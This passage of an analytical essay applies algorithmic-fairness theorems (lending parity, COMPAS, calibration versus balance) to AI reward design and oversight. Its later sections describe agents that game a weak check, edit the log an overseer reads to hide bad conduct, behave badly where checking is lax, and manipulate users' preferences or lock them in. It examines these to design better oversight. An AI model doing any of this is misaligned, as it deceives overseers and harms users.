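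They compare the actual world with an imagined one in which the "correct" and "wrong" labels on the accepted answers are swapped. The check accepts the same answers in both worlds, so the rewards, the training records and every update to the policy are identical. An update that makes wrong answers rarer in one world therefore makes correct answers rarer in the other. This means that no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also reducing correct ones. An auditor faced the same problem with the two lenders whose statistics were identical.

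The result covers the most common restraint, a penalty on the KL divergence K, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference. If training starts at the reference with a share p₀ of answers accepted, and β is the weight of the penalty, then in their idealized model of training

K ≤ (1 − p₀)/β,

and the probability of an accepted wrong answer can change by at most √(K/2). With p₀ = 0.5 and β = 10, that is at most 16 percentage points. With β = 0.1 the limit comes out above 1, so it rules out nothing. And at any weight the bound applies to improvements as much as to deterioration. Moya and colleagues give an example in which a related penalty, which pulls the relative probability of two answers back towards the reference, undoes progress that the policy had already made. Such restraints may still help on particular tasks, where the wrong answers happen to lie far from the reference.

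A guarantee needs information from outside the check. In their experiment, a small language model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the check looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also revealed during training whether accepted answers were correct, and used this to correct the updates, 97.2% of answers were correct. Revealing it for only a quarter of accepted answers still gave 95.2%. The language model that writes Baldo and colleagues' penalties is another outside source, but it supplies an opinion about bad habits rather than the true correctness of answers.

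## What does the constraint cost, and who bears the cost?

Suppose the bank can measure dependence perfectly and foresee exactly who will repay. If men and women repay at different rates, it must still make mistakes to satisfy independence. Say 60% of men and 30% of women would repay. The only way to make no errors is to lend to exactly those people, but then the bank lends to men at twice the rate of women, which violates independence.

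Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put a number on this. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the good outcome, and its error rate is the share about whom the decision is wrong. They prove that under exact parity

error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ |base rate 1 − base rate 2|.

In the example the two error rates must add up to at least 0.3. Let a be the share of applicants who get loans, which parity makes the same for both groups. If 60% of men would repay and only 50% get loans, the bank has wrongly turned away at least 10% of men. In general, a group with base rate b has an error rate of at least |b − a|. The sum is therefore at least |0.6 − a| + |a − 0.3|, which for any a is at least 0.3, the distance between 0.6 and 0.3.

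The bound weights both groups equally, but a bank that minimizes its total errors will not. If men make up 90% of applicants, the bank makes the fewest errors by lending to 60% of each group. Its overall error rate is then only 3%, but all the errors are about women, 30% of whom receive loans they won't repay.

If partial parity lets the lending rates differ by some amount, the error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates minus that amount. Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on 1994 American census data to predict who earned at least $50,000, using an adversary to hide sex. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women.

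| Weight on the adversary | Gap between men's and women's predicted rates | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 29.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 36.0% |

Closing most of the gap reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, but closing the last 0.4 points reduced it by another 3.5. The theorem doesn't predict either drop. Even without the adversary, the error rates added up to 27.5%, well above the floor of 19.7% for exact parity. The bound rules out a nearly perfect model with exact parity, but it doesn't imply that an ordinary model must become less accurate to reach parity.

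### Small costs in practice

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) looked for a trade-off between fairness and accuracy in four programs that can help only a limited number of people or projects. A county in Kansas picks 500 people for mental-health outreach, to keep them from returning to jail. San José picks apartment buildings to inspect, and El Salvador's education ministry picks 10,000 students at risk of dropping out. The fourth case uses public data to pick 1,000 school crowdfunding projects that may not reach their goal.

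The researchers measured each list's precision, the share of the list that really had the predicted problem. They defined fairness as equal recall, which requires the list to include the same share of those in need from every group. Before correction, recall in the jail program was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in the student program the disparity reached 250%. Using separate cutoffs for each group greatly reduced these disparities, including on later data the models had not seen. Precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four programs.

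This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about independence. Equal recall is part of separation, which a perfect predictor satisfies. Short lists probably also help keep the loss of accuracy small. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that when a program can reach only the highest-risk people, there are many true cases on both sides of the cutoff, so replacing a few names reduces accuracy little. They expect larger losses where programs reach further down the list, or where the data predict one group's outcomes much less well.

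There is also a general reason to expect the first steps to be cheap. The last person accepted in one group and the first person rejected in the other have almost the same chance of success, so swapping them costs almost nothing. Each further swap involves people further apart. The census results have roughly this shape. (The explanation is an inference, and neither paper tests it.)

### When the records are wrong

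Now suppose that 60% of women would repay, like the men, but the bank's records are missing half of the women's repayments. The recorded base rates are still 0.6 and 0.3. A bank that lends to exactly the people who would repay satisfies parity and makes no mistakes. Judged by its own records, however, it is wrong about 30% of women. All of this apparent error comes from the missing repayments, and it equals the minimum the theorem allows.

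Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that for any such dataset there are ideal distributions on which a single classifier is both the fairest and the most accurate. A trade-off appears when the same classifier's accuracy is measured on the biased data. *How to be fair?* (2024) therefore calls the trade-off false. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes a simulation by Wick and colleagues in which fairness and accuracy rose together once the test labels were fair.

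Real data with both kinds of label are rare, but *How to be fair?* reports that controlled experiments on such data support the claim. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used data on 856 students that included both people's guesses of their school results and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses and tested them on the actual results, to see how well fairness methods work when the test labels are less biased than the training labels. The dataset is small, and the actual results may also contain some bias.

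An ideal distribution can exist without the real world matching it. Women might in fact repay loans less often, perhaps because employers underpay them. The records would then be accurate even though the situation is unjust, and the extra loans that parity requires would default. Dismissing a measured loss therefore requires evidence about how the labels came about.

For an agent, the reward plays the part of the label. In the simulated recommender whose designers penalized preference shifts, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, but the articles suited users' initial tastes much better. Someone who counts clicks will call that an expensive penalty. Someone who thinks that clicks from manipulated users were never worth anything will say that most of the cost is a measurement error. (The comparison is an inference. Initial tastes aren't an unbiased standard either.)

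### Costs without a beneficiary

A constraint can also leave every group worse off. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of diabetes screening. Screening takes time and money, so patients benefit on balance only if their risk is above about 1.5%. By that standard, 93% of Asian patients in an American health survey should get a test, compared with 76% of white patients.

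Equal screening rates would mean testing the riskiest 85% of each group. The risk cutoff for white patients falls to about 1%, so some get a test that does more harm than good. For Asian patients it rises to about 2.5%, so some who would benefit are not tested. Nobody gains from the missed tests, because the country can afford to screen every adult. Removing race from the risk model has a similar effect, with nearly 14% of Asian patients missing a useful test and about 9% of white patients getting an unnecessary one.

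In a simulation by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, a city has $10,000 for rides to court, and its Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average. Maximizing the number of people who get to court produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides produces 710. Twenty more people miss court and may end up in jail, but the help is shared more evenly, and a reasonable person could choose either allocation.

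### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that causal fairness constraints usually have the first kind of cost. Picture people with a say in college admissions who care about graduation and about diversity, but in different proportions. For each of them, the value of admitting an applicant is

chance of graduating if admitted + λ · (1 if the applicant is from an underrepresented group, otherwise 0),

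where λ is zero or more and varies from person to person. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other policy, with no more places, is better in the eyes of all of them. The theorem is that for almost every population of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of several causal criteria is strongly dominated. The criteria include path-specific fairness and a version of separation that asks whether applicants would graduate if admitted.

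For the second of these, the reason is that the college has too few cutoffs to adjust. An undominated policy must use a cutoff within each group, since otherwise the college could replace a weaker applicant with a stronger one from the same group, and everyone would prefer the result. With two groups, the two cutoffs are fixed by the number of places and the requirement of equal admission rates among future graduates. The criterion also requires equal rates among those who wouldn't graduate, which these cutoffs satisfy only if the population happens to make the rates match.

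The theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within a group and on who is worth admitting at all, so that they disagree only about the balance between groups. It also assumes that applicants' value varies smoothly, without large numbers of exact ties. "Almost every" allows exceptions, but they are so rare that a slight random change to the population would normally eliminate them.

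More importantly, the theorem assumes that everyone cares only about who gets in and who graduates. It doesn't cover someone who thinks it wrong for coaching to affect admission, whatever the results, and who could therefore consistently prefer the constrained policy. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is. In the admissions example the loss is very large, because path-specific fairness forces the college to use the lottery described earlier, which gives everyone the same chance of admission. Versions of the criterion that compare broader classes of applicants can avoid the lottery, but the resulting policies are typically still dominated.

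Plain independence isn't on the theorem's list. It adds only one condition, so a college with two cutoffs can meet it and still be efficient, at the price of fewer graduates in exchange for more diversity. In the diabetes case even this isn't possible, because without a limit on tests the right cutoff is 1.5% for everybody. (Both remarks are inferences from the argument about cutoffs.)

Separation can also force a decision maker to ignore its data, as an example in *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows. Suppose a lender sees only a report of whether each applicant would repay. The report is always right for one group and wrong 20% of the time for the other. If the lender accepts applicants with good reports with probability g and those with bad reports with probability b, then applicants who would repay are accepted with probability g in the first group and 0.8g + 0.2b in the second.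 Separation requires these probabilities to be equal, which happens only if g = b, so the lender must ignore the report. If the groups are the same size, a report that was wrong 10% of the time for both would be no more accurate on average, but the lender could use it without violating separation.

### Loans that hurt the borrower

So far an extra loan has counted as a benefit to the person who gets it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) drop that assumption in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, and a policy's effect on a group is the average change in its members' scores.

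Suppose the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits from borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Repayment adds 50 points to a credit score and default removes 100, so borrowers gain on average if their chance is above two thirds. In group A, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, another 20% have a 75% chance and the other 60% have a 50% chance. In group B, 80% have a 90% chance and 20% have a 50% chance. (The numbers are illustrative and fit the assumptions of the model.)

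Without the constraint, the bank lends to 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Under parity, it must lend to the same percentage of each group, and it chooses the most profitable percentage, which depends on how many of its applicants belong to group A.

| Policy | Lending rate, A and B | Average score change in A | Average score change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20% and 80% | +7 | +28 |
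| Parity, A under a quarter of applicants | 80% and 80% | −0.5 | +28 |
| Parity, A between a quarter and two thirds | 40% and 40% | +9.5 | +14 |
| Parity, A over two thirds | 20% and 20% | +7 | +7 |

If group A is small, the bank protects its profits from group B by keeping the rate at 80%. It then has to lend to many people in group A who have only a 50% chance of repaying and who lose an average of 25 points each. If group A is medium-sized, it gains from parity, because the new loans go to people with a 75% chance of repaying, whom the bank had been too cautious to lend to. If group A is large, parity doesn't help it and only takes loans away from group B.

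Liu and colleagues prove that all these outcomes are possible in general. They also prove that an unconstrained bank never lowers a group's average score, as long as it is more cautious than borrowers need to be. Equalizing lending rates among people who would repay can also do harm, and sometimes gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than it would get with no constraint. Softening the constraint into a penalty leads to the same range of outcomes. But a bank that underestimates the disadvantaged group lends it too little to begin with, so a constraint has more room to help.

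Their alternative is to maximize the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 40% of group A and keep lending to 80% of group B. The bank would need a good model of how loans affect people, which parity does not require. Their model covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal is harmless on average.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use similar dynamics to argue that the cost of fairness can disappear after deployment. They judge each policy by the population it creates. When a fairness criterion improves the position of the worst-off group without reducing anyone's access to loans, policies with too little weight on fairness are dominated if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point makes them less costly to the bank next time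 than refusing them would. Dominated means that a fairer policy would have been better for one side and no worse for the other. If the criterion can also reduce lending to the advantaged group, the bank's gains on one group must outweigh its losses on the other.

There is a catch when the bank measures its success by accuracy. Valdrighi and colleagues show that it can then do better because applicants have become less creditworthy, presumably since clear defaulters are easy to classify. The recommender in the opening section earned more clicks by making its users predictable, which is much the same thing. (The comparison is an inference.)

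### How much can an agent gain through a protected variable?

A similar bound holds for agents, with influence in place of lending rates. Let Z be the protected variable and r(z) the part of the reward that depends on its value, and suppose r(z) always lies between 0 and M. Let P be the distribution of Z under the baseline and Q its distribution under the agent's policy. The total variation distance between them is the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. If the constraint keeps this distance at or below e, then

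E_Q[r] − E_P[r] = Σ (Q(z) − P(z)) · r(z) ≤ M · Σ over z with Q(z) > P(z) of (Q(z) − P(z)) ≤ M · e.

The first inequality drops the negative terms and replaces each remaining r(z) by its largest possible value. The last sum is the total variation distance. In words, the agent can move at most a share e of the probability, and each unit it moves can earn at most M. Inequalities of this form are standard in decision theory. Van Rooyen, for instance, bounds the difference between two tests' lowest achievable losses by the largest possible loss times a distance of this kind. (The bound is therefore proved, and applying it to influence is the inference.)

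Suppose that a radicalized reader clicks ten more times a week than a moderate one, so M = 10, and that the constraint sets e = 0.05. The site can gain at most half a click per reader per week through its influence on opinions. It reaches that limit by radicalizing 5% of its readers completely and leaving the others alone.

If the agent would gain G through the variable without the constraint, the constraint removes at least G − M · e of it. This has the same form as Zhao and Gordon's lower bound for partial parity, which is the gap in base rates minus the tolerance. The agent may make up some of the loss in other ways, but its reward through Z falls most where influence would have earned it the most. The tolerance allows a larger gain the longer a reader stays. If a radicalized reader stays for 100 weeks, M is 1,000 clicks, and the same 5% is worth up to 50 clicks per reader.

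Under a penalty rather than a limit, the agent loses λ for each unit of total variation. Its net gain through Z is then at most (M − λ) · e, so influencing Z brings no net gain once λ is above M. In the ice-cream example, M is 9, the difference between the short path and the long one, and a weight above 9 kept the agent from pushing anyone into the river.

The bound fails if the reward depends jointly on Z and another variable correlated with it. The agent that played chess to lose left each side's chance of being the rewarded one at 50%, which makes e zero, but it raised its expected reward from about a half to nearly 1 because the reward also depended on which side won. If Z is instead the pair of the rewarded side and the winning side, the agent moved about half of the probability, and with M = 1 the bound allows a gain of about a half, which is what the agent got. A designer who relies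 on the bound therefore has to include in Z everything that combines with it to produce reward.

### When is the lost reward a real loss?

Suppose a tutoring program raises the share of students who pass an exam from 40% to 80%. If its designers treat students' knowledge, as measured by the exam, as a protected variable and limit the program's influence on it to e = 0.1, at most 50% can pass, so at least 30 fewer students in every 100 pass than would have without the limit. The same formula applies to the site that radicalizes its readers, and it doesn't take into account whether people wanted the change.

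The constraint on the news site is meant to remove those clicks. They were like the false entries in the bank's records, because the reward counted them even though the designers didn't value them. For the tutor, the loss is real, like the defaults on extra loans when the base rates really differ. Most uses fall between these two cases. For example, an assistant that persuades a smoker to quit changes a preference on purpose, and many smokers would welcome that change.

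A limit on the total shift also lets the agent choose whom to influence. It will use up its allowance on the people whose change brings the most reward. These are the people it can help most if the reward measures benefit to the user, but the people it can exploit most profitably if the reward measures revenue. In the second case, a user who badly needs help but brings in little money gets none. Similarly, the bank in Liu and colleagues' model chose the common lending rate by profit, which harmed a small disadvantaged group.

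Their remedy carries over in some cases. Where designers can say what counts as improvement, as with exam results or blood pressure, they can reward the improvement directly and leave the variable unprotected. They can't do this for political opinions, because the reason for protecting those was that nobody could say which opinions an agent should produce. This suggests keeping strict limits for variables without an agreed direction of improvement, even though some welcome influence will be lost. (The argument of this subsection is an inference, and no experiment seems to have compared the two approaches on the same agent.)

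### A penalty with nothing to earn

If an agent is only trying to avoid a penalty, its best policy is often to do nothing. For an influence penalty with an inaction baseline, this follows from the formula, because doing nothing produces no deviation and no policy can produce less. *RLVP* reports an experiment in which training produced such a policy.

A language model with 30 billion parameters was trained to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One version was penalized for each step that Lean rejected and got no reward for completing a proof. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs, since the surest way to avoid rejected steps is to attempt none. When a credit for progress was added, one run reached full success, but the other two collapsed. Versions that received only positive signals kept working in every run. Results varied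 a lot at this scale, so the paper relies on the pattern rather than exact figures. The penalty was for errors, not influence, so applying the result to influence penalties is an inference.

On a hard task, an agent may learn to be passive before it ever succeeds, even if the formula includes an outcome reward. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. If every attempt fails, they all receive the same outcome reward, so their scores differ only in the penalty, and the attempt that did least may score best.

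*RLVP* recommends penalizing specific bad actions, never a lack of progress, and pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct action. It also starts training with a few demonstrations, because a credit can't reinforce something the model never tries. With these measures, the penalty doesn't have to make an agent passive. In the shell-command tests where harmful actions fell about sixfold, the penalized agent took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 for the agent trained on outcomes alone.

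## Can all the reasonable requirements hold at once?

A bank that has accepted the cost of independence may want something more from its credit scores. A score of 0.7 should mean the same chance of repayment for a woman as for a man, which is what sufficiency requires. If men and women repay at different rates, however, no score can satisfy both criteria. Write R for the score, with A for the group and Y for repayment as before. For any group a,

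P(Y=1 | A=a) = Σ P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) · P(R=r | A=a) = Σ P(Y=1 | R=r) · P(R=r) = P(Y=1),

where the sums run over all scores r. The first step sorts the group's members by score. The second drops a twice, once by sufficiency and once by independence. Since a has disappeared from the result, every group must have the same base rate. In words, if equal shares of men and women get each score, and each score goes with the same chance of repayment, then equal shares of men and women must repay. Better data or a cleverer model can't change this.

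The bank can come close to both criteria only if the base rates are close. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) includes the inequality

gap in base rates ≤ gap in average scores + difference in calibration gaps,

where a group's calibration gap is the distance, with its sign, between its base rate and its average score. Suppose 60% of men and 30% of women repay. Average scores of 0.5 and 0.4 differ by only 0.1, but they underrate men by 0.1 and overrate women by 0.1. These calibration gaps differ by 0.2, and the two sides of the inequality are equal at 0.3. The bank can shift the discrepancy between the two terms but can't get rid of it.

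Ashurst and colleagues prove an identity that includes separation as well. With I for mutual information,

I(R; A) − I(Y; A) = I(R; A | Y) − I(Y; A | R).

From left to right, the terms are the violation of independence, the dependence already present in the outcomes, the violation of separation and the violation of sufficiency. No term can be negative, so the violations of independence and sufficiency must add up to at least the dependence already present.

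Independence also conflicts with separation, at least when there are only two outcomes. Under separation, the share of a group with base rate p that gets score r is

p · P(R=r | Y=1) + (1 − p) · P(R=r | Y=0).

Independence requires this share to be the same in every group. If the base rates differ, that is possible only when people who repay and people who default are equally likely to get each score, so the score cannot help predict who will repay.

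### The dispute over COMPAS

The remaining conflict, between separation and sufficiency, became a public controversy before most people knew it was a theorem. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with two years of records from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk, and among those who did, they were about half as likely to have been labeled low-risk.

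Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with the label reoffended. Other critics of the investigation showed that the scores were well calibrated by race. Both sides had their facts right, but ProPublica was in effect testing separation while its critics were testing sufficiency.

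Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the disagreement with one equation. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends and PPV the share of its high-risk members who do. Let FPR be the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label and FNR the share of reoffenders without one. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If PPV is the same for both groups, FPR and FNR can't both be. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of high-risk defendants in each group reoffend and that the tool misses 30% of reoffenders in each group. The equation then gives a false positive rate of 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. ProPublica's critics also objected that its cutoff for "high risk",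 a score above 4, was too low, but Chouldechova found that a cutoff of 7 still left a significant imbalance.

The imbalance matters because courts act on the label. Suppose a high-risk label adds twelve months to a sentence. At the rates above, Black defendants who would never have reoffended would serve on average more than two months longer than white defendants who would never have reoffended.

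The base rates used in the equation came from arrest records. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if the police are more likely to arrest members of one group after the same crime, that group will look more criminal in the data. Part of the gap between 51% and 39% could therefore be measurement error. If the whole gap were error, a tool could in principle satisfy every criterion when measured against actual crimes, but nobody could confirm that from arrest records.

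Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the conflict for scores in general. They ask for calibration within each group, so that a fraction z of the people with score z reoffend. They also ask for balance, meaning that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups and so do non-reoffenders. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y that of reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

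(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) · (1 − y).

For the Broward groups, this means x = 1.04(1 − y) and x = 0.64(1 − y). Balance requires the same x and y in both equations, and the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, a score that is always right. The requirements are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The theorem also applies to a human judge who estimates risks without software. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which requirement to give up.

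### How close can a score come?

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score which nearly meets all their conditions must come from a case where prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* puts a number on the conflict:

gap in base rates × average error ≤ difference in calibration gaps + weighted average of the two balance gaps.

The average error is the mean distance between score and outcome in one group. The balance gaps are the differences between the groups' average scores, measured separately for reoffenders and non-reoffenders. In Broward County the base rates differ by 0.12. If, for illustration, a perfectly calibrated score is off by 0.4 on average, the balance gaps must average at least 0.048, or about five points on a scale of 100. That minimum is well below the disparities ProPublica reported, but the two aren't directly comparable,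 because ProPublica's figures depend on a cutoff, which turns small differences in scores into different labels.

In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett study the options between full separation and full sufficiency, measuring violations with a family of quantities that includes mutual information. When the protected attribute can be worked out from the model's inputs, the best achievable combinations form a convex curve. A designer who starts with full sufficiency and gives up a little of it therefore improves separation more than the same sacrifice would later. The same holds in reverse for a designer who starts with full separation.

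Benger and Ligett prove that full sufficiency may be impossible when the inputs don't fully reveal the attribute. In the extreme case, the inputs carry no information about sex, so every score computed from them is independent of sex. The proof at the start of this section showed that independence and sufficiency together force equal base rates, so no such score can be sufficient if men and women repay at different rates. If a bank removes all information about sex from its data in that situation, at least some scores will correspond to different repayment rates for men and women.

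Separation and sufficiency can also hold together in less trivial cases. Suppose a loan can end in four ways: repaid early, repaid on time, repaid in part or not repaid at all. Sex affects whether borrowers repay in full but has no further effect on how the loan ends. It follows from the definitions that a score that always identifies full repayment, but reveals nothing else, satisfies both criteria, even though the base rates differ and the score is far from a perfect prediction of how the loan ends. This isn't possible with only two outcomes.

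### An overseer's verdict in place of a score

Now suppose that an overseer passes or fails each piece of work by an AI agent. The agent's policy π can play the part of the group, its conduct C that of the outcome, and the overseer's verdict V that of the score. Two requirements sound reasonable. The agent should have no influence over the overseer, so verdicts should have the same distribution whatever the policy. A pass should also be equally trustworthy whichever policy earned it, so that conduct, given the verdict, has the same distribution whatever the policy. But then for every policy π,

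P(C=c | π) = Σ P(C=c | V=v, π) · P(V=v | π) = Σ P(C=c | V=v) · P(V=v) = P(C=c).

All policies behave alike. If two policies differ at all in their conduct, then either the policy affects the verdicts or a pass means different things for different policies. (The algebra is the fairness proof with new names. Applying it to oversight is an inference.)

As with the news recommender, designers can experiment here by running two policies on the same tasks. Any difference in the verdicts is then an effect of the policy.

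Of these requirements, independence is the one to drop. If the reward comes from the overseer's verdict, independence gives every policy the same expected reward, so training can't favor one policy over another. Designers who ask for an uninfluenceable learning process want the agent to be unable to change the standard by which the overseer judges it, which is a different requirement.

Separation fits oversight better. It requires

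P(V=v | C=c, π) = P(V=v | C=c),

so the policy may affect the verdict, but only through conduct. Suppose the overseer passes 95% of good conduct and 10% of bad conduct, whichever policy is responsible. A policy that behaves well in a share g of cases then has a pass rate of

0.95g + 0.10(1 − g) = 0.10 + 0.85g.

A policy can earn more passes only by behaving well more often, so the policy with the most passes is also the best behaved, even though the overseer makes mistakes. Similarly, Ashurst and colleagues prove that when there are two possible outcomes, the predictions of a model that satisfies separation can't differ more between groups than the outcomes do. In the overseer's case, the gap between two policies' pass rates is 85% of the gap between their rates of good conduct.

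Separation has a moral basis in criminal justice, because people who behave alike deserve like treatment. That isn't the reason for wanting it here. It is useful because it leaves the agent no way to gain approval except by better conduct. (This argument, too, is an inference.)

### An agent that changes what the overseer sees

Suppose an agent behaves badly in 30% of cases and hides two thirds of that bad conduct by editing the log that the overseer reads. The overseer passes hidden bad conduct at the same rate as good conduct. Whether separation detects this depends on what the auditor counts as conduct.

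| | By actual conduct | By the log |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are bad | 30% | 10% |
| Good cases that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Bad cases that pass | 67% | 10% |
| Share of passes that are bad | 23% | 1.2% |

An honest agent's bad conduct would pass only 10% of the time, so the figure of 67% is a clear violation of separation. But an auditor who takes the log as the truth finds exactly the pass rates that the overseer is supposed to have. Arrest records cause the same difficulty in criminal justice, except that the police don't usually let defendants edit them. (The numbers are illustrative, and the comparison is an inference.)

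A very detailed description of conduct also causes trouble. An auditor might treat "bad and hidden" as a separate kind of conduct. If the overseer passes 95% of such cases under every policy, separation holds, because the policy affects the verdict only by changing how often the agent hides things, but training will still reward hiding. The description should therefore include everything that ought to affect the verdict and nothing else. Deciding what belongs in it is a judgement, like the admissions committee's decision about which paths from race to admission were acceptable.

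Some violations of separation are desirable. Suppose an agent writes such clear reports that the overseer passes 99% of its good conduct and only 2% of its bad conduct. The verdict then depends on the policy as well as the conduct, so strict separation would forbid the clear reports along with the edited log. It seems more sensible to use a one-sided version, which would let a policy make good conduct more likely to pass and bad conduct less likely to, but not the reverse. That would permit clear reports while still forbidding hiding. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule.

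An agent can violate separation without tampering with the overseer or the log. If it behaved well where the overseer checks carefully and badly where the overseer knows little, its bad conduct would pass more often than another agent's. For the purpose of oversight, this should count as a violation.

Designers can check for any of this only in cases where they know the truth. If an agent behaves badly 1% of the time, a thousand thoroughly investigated cases will contain about ten bad ones. If the overseer's true pass rate for bad work is 10%, it would pass about one of the ten, and could easily pass none or two by chance. Designers could get more data by adding bad work from another source, but that would show how the overseer treats undisguised bad work, not how well this agent can disguise its own.

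### What a pass means

Sufficiency fails even if separation holds perfectly. We can see this by comparing two honest agents, over 1,000 cases each, under the overseer who passes 95% of good conduct and 10% of bad conduct.

| | Agent with 1% bad conduct | Agent with 30% bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Good cases that pass | 940.5 | 665 |
| Bad cases that pass | 1 | 30 |
| Share of passes that are bad | about 0.1% | about 4.3% |

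The overseer applies the same standard to both agents, but a pass is about forty times as likely to be a mistake when it is given to the second agent. Anyone who learned to trust the first agent's passes will trust the second agent's passes too much.

To make the passes equally reliable without failing more good work, the overseer would have to pass only 0.24% of the second agent's bad work instead of 10%. That accuracy may not be achievable. If it is, the overseer should probably apply it to both agents, but then the first agent would also get fewer bad passes, and the two agents' passes would again differ in reliability. The difference disappears completely only if the overseer never passes bad work.

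The conflict is less serious than in the COMPAS case, because different people can use the verdict in different ways. Training can use the raw verdict, for which separation is the important property. Someone who decides whether to rely on a piece of work can combine the verdict with what they know about the agent, and treat a pass from the second agent as having a 4.3% chance of being wrong. A judge who adjusted a risk score for the defendant's race in the same way would be treating people differently because of their race. Nobody has a comparable objection to judging an agent by its record. (This resolution is an inference.)

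The adjustment requires an estimate of how often the agent misbehaves. If separation holds, we can get this from the pass rate, since the share of cases in which the agent behaves well is g = (pass rate − 0.10)/0.85. The second agent passes 69.5% of the time, which gives g = 0.70, the correct value. The agent that edits its log passes 86.5% of the time, which gives g = 0.90 even though it behaves well in only 70% of cases, so the estimate is wrong in the case where it matters most.

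Training also changes how reliable a pass is, even when the overseer stays the same. A pass becomes more reliable if the agent's rate of bad conduct falls from 30% to 1%, and less reliable if the rate later rises.

### When the standard itself can change

So far "good conduct" has had a fixed meaning. But if the overseer is a user whose preferences the agent can change, separation doesn't settle whether the conduct was good, because the user's judgment may depend on what the agent has already done. Carroll and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the reluctant poet, model this problem as a dynamic reward Markov decision process. The reward function depends on the person's current "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and moods.

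The paper's main example concerns a man named Bob. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or does nothing, which leaves him as he was or returns him to his natural state. Each version of Bob has an opinion about both actions.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's rating | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob's rating | −100 | 100 |

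Each version of Bob applies his rating to every step, including steps at which Bob is the other version. Natural Bob would not want to see conspiracy theories even if he came to believe in them. Over ten steps, he rates doing nothing at 100 and constant exposure at −1,000, while believing Bob rates doing nothing at −1,000 and constant exposure at 1,000. No policy is best for both versions, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem "normatively ambiguous".

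A common approach is to add up the ratings Bob gives at each step. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this when they maximize clicks over a long period. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because natural Bob is still rating, but each later one scores 100. Ten steps of exposure therefore total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, compared with 100 for doing nothing, so the system makes Bob a believer.

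Carroll and colleagues argue that adding the ratings makes sense only if a 100 from one version of Bob is worth as much as a 100 from the other, and it isn't obvious how anyone would establish that. This is their reply to a defender who might say that Bob is better off if the ratings are right. If natural Bob knew how the system would use his answers, he could also rate the first exposure at −10,000 to protect himself. Believing Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and the two would keep adjusting their ratings indefinitely.

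### Reward lock-in

The opposite approach is to freeze Bob's preferences at the start. This protects him if he starts in his natural state, but if he is already a believer, the system keeps him one and draws him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term others use for the entrenchment of a whole society's values.

Updating the learned preferences from time to time may not help, because a person the system has kept in one state will report the preferences that go with that state. The new data can then support what the system was already doing.

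Lock-in can happen without persuasion, as another of their examples shows. In a cooking game, people come to enjoy whatever they do. A player who starts out caring only about serving finished dishes happens to pass the onions and is about to put one in a pot, which would help the team. A robot that maximizes the player's initial preferences has a reason to block the player, because handling the onion would make the player enjoy doing so and lead to fewer served dishes later.

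### How far ahead the system plans

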